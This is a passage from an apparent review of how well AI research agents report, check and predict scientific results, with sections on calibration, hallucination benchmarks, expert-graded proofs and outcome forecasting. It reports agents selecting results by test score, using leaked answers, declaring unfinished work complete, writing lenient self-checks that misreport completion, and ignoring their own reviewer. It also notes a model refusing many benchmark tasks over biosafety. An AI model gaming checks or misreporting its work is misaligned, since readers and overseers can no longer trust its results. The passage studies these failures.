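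The clearest problem was post-hoc selection, which here means choosing what to report after seeing the test scores. Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each project and reversed their test scores, so that the candidate with the weakest training and validation results now had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that candidate before the change, but chose it 49% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

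Choosing a method by its test score inflates the reported result for the same reason that reporting the best of 20 comparisons does. If 20 methods are each truly 70% accurate and make independent errors, the best of them will typically score about 73% on a test with 1,000 questions.

A paper that reports one experiment doesn't show whether the AI agent ran one or 20. The logs list every experiment, and the code shows which data each one used. Luo and colleagues tested whether Gemini 2.5 Flash could detect four problems, including data leakage and badly chosen benchmarks, using sets of projects in which half had the problem being tested. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper and 74% when also given the logs and code. For data leakage, accuracy rose from 45.5% to 80%.

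Those figures may be optimistic, because the researchers planted the leakage by editing code and logs, and real leakage can be subtler. Even with the logs and code, the checker flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a problem, only about 22% of the checker's flags would be correct. Logs are still worth reading whichever model does the checking, because they can help trace where a number came from. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in agents' papers, uses a benchmark that makes this tracing possible by publishing every file from every run.

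People who run these systems can select among whole papers in the same way. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a paper that passed review at Agents4Science 2025, a conference for work with an AI system as its main author. Three other attempts failed during implementation or evaluation. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, notes that people chose which outputs to show in earlier demonstrations of automated research. Fujimura instead reports all five runs of a new system, each of which produced a paper with results that others can recompute.

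### A society of 936 agents

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) covers self-assessment on a much larger scale. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 laboratories shared a preprint server and chat rooms and wrote 936 studies. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, and in principle left the coding, debugging and editing to the agents. Most experiments used small downloadable language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code.

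*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in all. Agents that audited finished studies recomputed the main findings from the saved files and reproduced every claim they tested. The agents also didn't hide their failures, since only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

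Reproducing a number shows only that the code really produces it. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal whose agent referees read the text of each submission but not its code. When the referees stopped because their credits had run out, the agent editor read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious flaw in each:

- a program for verifying answers looked them up in the answer key
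- a prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover
- a script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer

Rerunning any of these studies would probably have reproduced its numbers. Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked test answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6% and the result was no longer statistically significant.

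The text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but this overstated their ability because they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. An objection was only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so it gave an editor almost no information about which version the referee had read.

The referees' criticisms became useful once a guest editor tested them, by turning 276 criticisms into scripts and running them on the data that came with the papers. Of the 156 criticisms the referees had considered major, 77 overturned the main conclusion. But 24 of the 120 they had considered minor did too, so the referees were also poor at judging which objections mattered.

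### No significant effect

The agents in the society were worst at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts with null results, 68% treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed.

How strongly a null result counts against an effect depends on the study's statistical power. With ten seedlings per group, a study misses an effect of half a standard deviation about 80% of the time. If there is no effect, it finds nothing 95% of the time. A null result is therefore only 95/80 ≈ 1.2 times as likely without the effect as with it, and a biologist should barely change their mind. With 63 seedlings per group, the study misses the effect only about 20% of the time, so the ratio is 95/20, or nearly 5, which is respectable evidence but not proof. A careful researcher would state in the abstract which effect sizes the data rule out.

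Some of the agents' findings had nothing to do with their hypotheses. In one case, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, and called the pattern a "collapse" of self-improvement.

### When the agent's own reviewer says no

An agent can also judge its work correctly and fail to act on that judgment. This happened in the CRUX experiment, which Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan cite as evidence of a gap between verifiable and open-ended work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the papers graded the results.

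One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. The authors gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 (reject) and the detection paper 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

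The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed almost every technical fault themselves. The authors thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. But the agents abandoned their best ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few detectors without success and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap", and it is the same mistake as treating a null result as proof of no effect.

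Both agents had good reason to know their papers were weak. Each could send drafts to a second agent that saw only the draft and a conference review form. In about fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections the human authors later made. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Their final reports cited a more lenient reviewing tool that had recommended accepting early drafts. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both left more than half their model budget unspent.

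It isn't clear how good the internal reviewer was, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report that they had failed instead. The scores are weak evidence about AI research in general, because there were only two papers and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. But a repeat of the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had most of the same problems, including underpowered experiments and the lack of an original contribution.

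Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a better story, although 7 of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. Subagents invented or misreported results in five cases, and the main agent caught all five before the final draft.

### Declaring success too early

False reports were much more common in a larger test. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, to propose unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and list the conditions a successful follow-up must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15 projects, in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. The agents knew the conditions in advance and had no time limit. If an agent stopped without judging its submission complete, Lee and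 colleagues restarted it, for up to five rounds.

None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. Many had more than one problem:

| Problem | Submissions affected, of 135 |
|---|---|
| The paper doesn't match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that the agent never completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out data during development | 23 |

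Lee and colleagues then read the full records of 64 randomly chosen submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had checked its own work too leniently. In 34, it noticed an unmet requirement but wrote it up as a limitation or accepted a poorer solution, without trying to fix it. In 21, it replaced required work with something smaller or easier.

In one example of lenient checking, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. Fable then wrote a program to check that every experiment had finished, but the program took its list of experiments from the same incomplete script. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. Fable relied on this report in later reviews. A comparison with the original plan would have revealed the gap.

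No submission was valid, but this result makes the agents look worse than they were, because missing one condition was enough to fail. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a plan timestamped before the experiments, were inadequate. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions for scientific success, GPT-6 Astra passed on 4 of its 15 projects. They didn't test how many human teams would have met every condition.

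Newer agents reported their results more honestly. Claude Opus 5 met 59.5% of the integrity conditions and Claude Opus 5.5 met 90.4%. GPT-6 Astra passed the whole integrity check on 11 of 15 projects, compared with 4 for Opus 5.5 and none for Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the submissions, so its lead may partly reflect bias towards its own work, but that wouldn't explain the improvement from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5.

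### Whether people do any better

Human researchers also overclaim and report selectively. Fa and Culjak acknowledge that p-hacking (trying analyses until one is significant) is older than research agents. Few of these studies measured people in the same way, so it is hard to say whether humans or AI systems are worse. Maier gives no human rate to compare with the 68% for misread null results, and Lee and colleagues give none for lenient checking.

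Two Gemini models rated 202 studies from the agent society and a matched set of human preprints from the same months, without information about who wrote them. On a ten-point scale, the agent studies scored 2.08 points higher than the human preprints for matching claims to evidence and 2.01 higher for experimental rigour, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance.

If these ratings are right, the agents overclaimed less than people did, despite all the misread null results. But their overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which followed a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones, so the procedure may matter more than whether the author is a person or an agent. The judges also read only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups mentioned by Maier failed a basic check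 with scrambled text. Such a judge might reward a paper for containing caveats, whether or not they are the right ones.

In the second comparison, agents introduced far fewer novel concepts than people, according to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026). Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies of continual learning, which is how a model learns new things without forgetting old ones, with 166 human papers from leading conferences. Of the human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies, and 76% proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11%. However, the human papers had all passed peer review, which tends to favour new methods that work, so the human figures may partly reflect selective reporting.

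Even if agents and people have the same bad habits, agents can do more damage because they can run extra analyses with almost no effort. Fa and Culjak argue that attempts to refute a claim have become just as easy, and want every claim from an agent's data analysis to come with a serious attempt to refute it. Selective reporting should also be easier to catch in agents, because an agent's log can record every analysis it tried, while a person who tried 20 may not remember them all. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for every AI-generated paper.

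## Confidence in wrong answers

An agent that overclaims in a paper makes its results look more certain than they are. A model can also overstate its certainty when it answers a single question, and if it gives its confidence as a number, testers can measure how far off that number is.

### Calibration, accuracy and abstention

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, about 90 of them are right. To measure calibration, a tester sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group. The result is the expected calibration error:

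ECE = Σ (nᵢ/N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here group *i* contains nᵢ of the N answers, with accuracy aᵢ and average confidence cᵢ. Suppose a model answers 200 questions about plants:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 50 points |
| 60% | 100 | 55 | 5 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 5 = 27.5 points. Some tests use a root-mean-square version, which squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so that large gaps count for more. In this example it gives 35.5 points.

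A model can be well calibrated without being accurate. A model that gets 10% of its answers right and always states 10% confidence has zero calibration error, but it is not much help. The model in the table could also reach zero by stating 47.5% for every answer, since 95 of the 200 are right, but its confidence would then no longer help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

A model's tendency to abstain, or answer "I don't know", is separate from its calibration. A model may attempt every question or decline most of them, whether or not it is well calibrated.

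### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of confidence on expert-level questions is *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which has 2,500 questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. The testers asked each model for an answer and a confidence between 0% and 100%. Every model had low accuracy and a high root-mean-square calibration error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the error was above 70 points for most models. A model that got 10% of the questions right would have an error of 70 points if it gave 80% confidence every time. These figures describe models from 2025.

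Some of the apparent overconfidence comes from errors in the answer key. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the physics questions and found 16 with incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. One, on metal fatigue, depended on a maximum number of loading cycles. The key assumed ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice, so a model that chose it would be marked wrong despite sound reasoning.

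Wrong answer keys distort measured calibration as well as measured accuracy. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in each of 100 answers, and 90 of them are right. If 16 of the keys are wrong and the model never matches a wrong one, the grader will accept only about 76 answers, and the model will look overconfident by 14 points even though it is perfectly calibrated. With 30 wrong keys, the gap would be 27 points. Wrong keys could explain a good part of the measured calibration error, but not most of an error above 70 points.

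*HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version of the exam and puts questions whose answers are still disputed in a separate set. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, includes another revision, the 1,000-question HLE-Diamond, in its ranking of models, as described in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The ranking also includes CritPt v2, a set of research-level physics problems, and Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of 70 research workflows from fields including the life and physical sciences. These three tests in the ranking score only whether the answer or finished work is correct, so their results don't measure confidence.

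### Questions a model should decline

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether a model declines to answer when it is unsure. The original version had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from law to engineering. The model can't search or use tools, and it is told to answer only if it is confident. A second model then grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

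The test's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula measures how often a model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it did not get right.

The current version has 3,000 questions, after the firm removed those that had become too easy. In autumn 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*.

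An accurate model can score badly because the rate covers only the questions it fails. Imagine two models that each face 100 questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 6 | 4 | 60% | 6% |
| Model B | 40 | 12 | 48 | 20% | 23% |

Model A has three times the hallucination rate of Model B but gives half as many wrong answers.

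Something similar happens in the real results, except that the more accurate model also makes more mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model in early November, with 68% of its answers right. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong and its hallucination rate was roughly 69% (22/32). Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. A user who can look up whatever the model declines to answer would probably prefer Carbon. Someone with no other source might prefer Fable for its extra correct answers, despite getting more than four times as many wrong ones.

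A low rate doesn't imply much knowledge either. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly.

Calling every wrong answer a guess is also slightly inaccurate. The rate includes wrong answers the model gave with full confidence and those it gave with low confidence, so it mixes poor calibration with failure to abstain. And because the test covers factual recall without search, it may not predict how a research agent behaves when it can look things up.

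### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues explain false answers partly by how models first learn from text. Many facts, such as people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised them can't work them out. They predict that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model that has completed only this first stage of training will give false answers about at least 20% of birthdays. When they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

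Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to do so because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Even a guess with a 5% chance of being right then scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 70 on average if it guesses and 60 if it says "I don't know". A developer who keeps whichever version scores higher will keep the one that guesses. Nine of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, including Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for "I don't know".

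Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. The expected score for an attempt is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, each error costs one point, and the model that guesses falls from 70 points to 40, while the honest one stays at 60. With a threshold of 75%, the deduction is three points. (The paper gives it as two, which is a slip: two points would correspond to a threshold of two thirds.)

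Artificial Analysis has partly done this. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of its overall ranking score, and avoiding hallucinations another 5%. With these weights, a model with 50% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate gains from guessing only if its chance of being right is above about 56%. But the three science and exam tests in the same ranking, which together carry more than twice as much weight, still give no credit for admitting ignorance.

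### Objections to the incentive account

Grading does not fully explain why models guess, since models that compete on the same tests have hallucination rates ranging from 4% to well over 50%. Rates also changed among Google's models within a year. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model on AA-Omniscience but had a hallucination rate of 88%. The rate for Gemini 4 Carbon was 11%. The questions changed in between, but hardly enough to explain so large a fall. Test scores may encourage guessing, but developers evidently have ways to counter that incentive.

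Human raters may also push models to sound certain. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and developers use such ratings to train models. Changing how tests score abstention would not remove this preference.

A language model can avoid making false statements by always answering "I don't know", as Kalai and colleagues note. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. In that proof, "I don't know" also counts as a departure from the right answer, so the proof doesn't establish the more pessimistic view that false answers are unavoidable.

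The remedy also depends on a model being able to tell when it is likely to be wrong. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* mentions evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Results on Humanity's Last Exam suggest that they are much less calibrated on hard questions, at least in the confidence they report. If a model can't tell its good answers from its bad ones, penalties for errors will make it decline more often but won't make the remaining answers more reliable.

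### Proofs for expert referees

Research mathematics is a good place to study confident errors, because a specialist can establish whether a proof works. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems that its contributors have solved but not yet published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports on the June 2026 round, in which four systems had 24 hours to solve ten problems without human help. One system returned nothing for one problem because of a technical fault, which left 39 submissions. Thirty experts graded them without knowing which system had written them. A submission passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

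Between them, the four systems solved seven of the ten problems. Of their 39 submissions, 17 passed, three needed major revisions, and the referees rejected 19. The best system, ProofCouncil, submitted passing solutions to six problems. Its main model, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did so for five when it worked alone.

According to the published summaries, four of the 22 failed submissions contained an open admission that they were incomplete, and two contained a half-hearted one. The summaries mention no admission in the other 16. None of the four came from ChatGPT working alone. OpenAI had given it a prompt that said not to stop "until a complete proof is achieved", which discourages the model from reporting failure. Two of the four came from systems that ran the same model inside their own software, so the model was capable of admitting a gap. With so few cases, the difference between ChatGPT alone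 and these systems is only suggestive.

One of ChatGPT's failed proofs attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. Guth's paper doesn't contain that theorem, which was essentially the statement ChatGPT had to prove. Another failure was much harder to spot. The problem was to decide whether a randomly disturbed physical system has at most one long-run statistical equilibrium. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof, but it cited a result as true everywhere when it is true only *almost* everywhere, which in mathematics allows for exceptions. Those exceptions were the main difficulty of the problem. ProofCouncil solved the same problem with a correct and novel argument. Someone outside the field would have had little chance of telling which of the two confident proofs was correct.

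The amount of detail in a solution was not a guide to whether it was correct either. The referees found that AI systems tended to write out routine steps in detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones. Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, called grading the solutions "kind of a painful, thankless task" (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

*From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that in the third round, in October 2026, incorrect solutions could score below zero, while blank submissions scored zero for correctness. On a scale from −1 to 1, a system that expects either a full point or a full deduction should submit only if its chance of being right exceeds 50%. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems and GPT-6 Astra solved seven. Siege,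 which runs on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five and solved three of the other five. ProofCouncil must have solved at least four of the five that Siege declined, although Siege may have judged its own chances correctly. The problems and the scoring both changed between rounds, so these results don't show how much the systems improved.

### One sign error and three withdrawals

A single sign error undermined all three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew in October 2026. According to Retraction Watch, the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. AI-written papers that build on one another can therefore fail together, even if the reasoning each later paper adds is correct.

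Three of the 722 manuscripts (0.4%) were withdrawn, but this counts only the errors found within a day. Adding the 14 repairs that Leech and colleagues counted brings the share with known problems to roughly 2%. The release was also highly selective. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts cover only 372 of them. In First Proof, by contrast, the referees saw nearly every attempt, including the bad ones.

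Using more AI systems as checkers reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, just above the gold-medal threshold. It submitted a proof only after a panel of AI checkers had accepted it. The official graders gave full marks to four of its six proofs and one point out of seven to each of the other two. A separate AI jury had also given those two proofs more credit than the official graders did.

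### What a proof checker changes

With a formal proof checker such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and the proof in a programming language, and a small program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules. If a sign error breaks a step, the program rejects the proof, however confidently the accompanying text is worded. This doesn't improve the model's calibration, but readers no longer have to rely on the model's confidence to judge whether the proof is valid.

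A person still has to confirm that the formal theorem means what the author intended, because Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Leech and colleagues found that 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean certificate, but four days after the release nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Checking the statement is usually far less work than checking the proof. For example, one 199-page paper proved that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a certain region. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so a mathematician can read it closely instead of the 199 pages.

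Most of natural science has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean, because an argument can be logically valid and still rest on a false belief about what happened in the laboratory. In Son and colleagues' test, o3 reported that two acid concentrations contradicted each other, and it took experts in materials science to see that one was the concentration before mixing and the other the concentration after. Lean could have checked the comparison of the two numbers, but not whether they described the same liquid.

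## Predicting results, replications and future discoveries

Outside mathematics, the closest equivalent to a proof checker is to have a forecaster predict the result of an experiment that nobody has run yet, then compare the prediction with the result. The same method works for predicting whether published findings will replicate and which topics a field will take up next.

High overall accuracy can hide a failure to predict surprising results. Suppose 80 of 100 experiments turn out as specialists expect and 20 don't. A forecaster who always predicts the expected result is right 80 times but misses every surprise. Another who correctly predicts 62 of the expected results and 12 of the surprises is right only 74 times, but a laboratory can learn something it didn't already believe from those 12 forecasts. Few studies score predictions of surprising results separately, so the evidence on them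 is mostly indirect.

### Neuroscience abstracts with altered results

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduced BrainBench, the best-known early test. Neuroscientists took 200 journal abstracts from 2023 and changed the findings in each, for example from "decreases" to "increases", while keeping the text coherent. The task is to pick the real version.

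The models didn't answer in words. The testers measured each version's perplexity, which is how unexpected a text is to a model:

PPL = exp(−(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier words))

Here t is the number of words or word pieces. If a model gives every next word a probability of 50%, the perplexity is 2, and at 25% it is 4. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Models averaged 81.4% accuracy, compared with 63.4% for 171 neuroscientists and 66.2% for the neuroscientists among them who rated their own expertise highest.

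To check whether the abstracts had been in the training data, the testers compared each text's perplexity with how far an ordinary compression program could shrink it, because a memorised text is easy for the model to predict but still hard to compress. The Gettysburg Address showed that pattern, but the abstracts didn't. Models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early ones were more likely to have appeared online before training ended.

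These checks don't rule out that the opening of an abstract hints at the results, since authors write it after they know them and usually lead up to them. Accuracy fell sharply when the models saw only the altered passage, but that would happen whether they reasoned from the methods to the result or noticed which ending the opening was written for. The neuroscientists read the same openings, so the comparison with them is fair, but 81% may overstate how well the models would predict an experiment's result in advance.

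BrainBench doesn't score surprising results separately, but abstracts that most experts got wrong are a rough substitute. Item difficulty for models and for people had a correlation of 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models, so the models weren't succeeding only on results that experts also found obvious.

### Forecasts of human behaviour

In the same year, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 play representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*). They used the difference between simulated groups as the predicted effect. These predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

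The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, reports that the correlation stayed high for studies not published or posted before GPT-4's training data ended. The predicted effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. Halving every prediction would correct that without changing the correlation. Bickley also notes that combining the model's forecasts with human ones beat either alone.

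Results were similar for a single difficult study. In *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024) found correlations between predicted and actual results of 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.87 for 119 experts and 0.07 for the older GPT-3.5.

More complicated effects are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* cites a study by Cui and colleagues in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with lower accuracy on those involving ethnicity, social norms or ethical dilemmas.

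Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested newer models more strictly by giving them the plans that economists had registered before their trials. Because the plans were written before the results were known, they couldn't leak the results as the text in BrainBench could. Vivalt used only papers whose results came out after each model's training data ended, and gave the models no web access.

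GPT-6 Astra made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, but the mean was 0.098 because some forecasts missed by much more. A few papers accounted for much of the squared error, so the averages are little guide to how well the model predicts unusual trial results.

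### Which research idea will work better

AI companies want to know which ideas are worth their limited computing time. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on a shared test. After training on such pairs, a small model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) picked the better idea in 77.1% of test pairs. GPT-5, without this training, picked the better idea in 61.1%.

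A pair counted as correct only if the model chose the right idea in both orders of presentation. Guessing separately for each order would score 25%, while tossing one coin per pair and keeping the same answer in both orders would score 50%. On papers from 2024 onwards outside language technology, the trained model scored 45.7%, GPT-5 46.0% and the best trained variant 49.1%. Inconsistent answers lower these scores, so they don't rule out some ability to pick the right idea, but the small model no longer had a lead. The variant that scored 49.1% did better on an independent set of pairs, scoring 67.5% compared with 51.4% for the older GPT-4.1 with a search system.

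The main test set contained no ideas from the training set, but both sets came from the same leaderboards and years, so the small model could learn which kinds of method tend to win there. Newer methods usually beat older ones, and nearly all the trained variants favoured newer ideas when the gap in performance was widest. One variant's output included "more recent" as the reason, although the descriptions had no dates. This preference usually helps, but it is unreliable when an older method is still competitive.

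New experiments avoid the problem of published answers. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had three models propose 288 changes to working programs, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. They then ran the changes and compared the results with five models' predictions:

| Model | Right direction | R² | Slope of predicted on actual change |
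|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 |

R² is the share of the variation that predictions and outcomes have in common. The slope measures how much the prediction rises for each unit of real change. For changes that improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2.

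Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes. But any sensible forecaster appears to do this when someone picks out the large changes afterwards, because part of each extreme result is unforeseeable. If predicted change is regressed on actual change, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of only 0.49. Regressing actual change on predicted change shows whether the predictions themselves are too small. The two slopes multiply to R², so for Opus 5.5, whose first slope was 0.61, the second is 0.49/0.61 ≈ 0.80. This means that when it predicted a change of 1, the real change averaged about 0.8. By this measure all five models predicted changes that were too large, as GPT-4 did in social science.

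Even imperfect forecasts save computing time. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, had a model choose which of 15 candidate programs a research agent would run next. The agent's average score rose from 0.684 to 0.711, and to 0.729 when the model could run small pilot experiments first. Running every candidate and keeping the one with the best validation score would have given 0.748, so the forecasts achieved about 40% of the possible gain without pilots and 70% with them.

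### Experiments in chemistry and biology

Predictions have been less successful in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions about experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, drawn from papers published after March 2025. Fifteen models without web search scored between 14% and 26%, and specialists scored about 20%.

The specialists also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. They were right about 80% of the time on the results they rated most predictable and 5% of the time on those they rated least predictable. Models gave such ratings too, but their accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. They were more accurate, though, on the questions that the specialists considered predictable. Grouping results by predictability is close to scoring surprises separately, but not quite the same, because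 an unpredictable result needn't contradict anyone's expectations.

*Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models as research agents that ranked laboratory experiments by outcome, such as reaction yield. Experts avoided comparisons that a simple trend would answer, such as a rising series of concentrations. Each agent had eight hours, web access and a graphics processor for simulations. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random rankings average 0.

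Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the 100 public tasks, 0.478, but it refused 56 of them for biosafety reasons. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431 at medium effort. The typical run put 64% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. The testers considered how difficult tasks were for GPT-6 Astra when choosing the final public set, so these scores partly reflect how hard they wanted the benchmark to be.

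To rule out contamination, Tu and colleagues added 16 tasks from unpublished experiments and chose them without using model scores. The 11 set-ups that completed at least nine of these tasks scored between 0.206 and 0.405, all better than chance.

Two of the private tasks show how uneven this ability is. In one, the agents ranked battery liquids by how well they conduct ions, and every set-up scored between 0.89 and 0.95. In the other, they ranked eight such liquids by electrochemical window, the range of voltages a liquid withstands before it breaks down. Scores ranged from −0.55 to 0.07, so many agents had the order partly backwards.

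Agents also agreed with one another more than with the measurements (0.52 compared with 0.33), so a vote among them would repeat many of the same mistakes. GPT-6 Astra ran almost five times as long at maximum effort but scored no higher. In Bansal and colleagues' test, however, extra reasoning raised the R² of Opus 5.5 from 0.35 to 0.49.

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, asked models to judge hypotheses about drug effects, gene editing and human genetics. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. If 30% of hypotheses are true, a forecaster who answers 30% every time scores 0.21. Without special training, leading models did about as well as a forecaster who always gives the base rate, the share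 of hypotheses that are true. Training that rewarded accurate probabilities improved them significantly.

### Whether a finding will replicate

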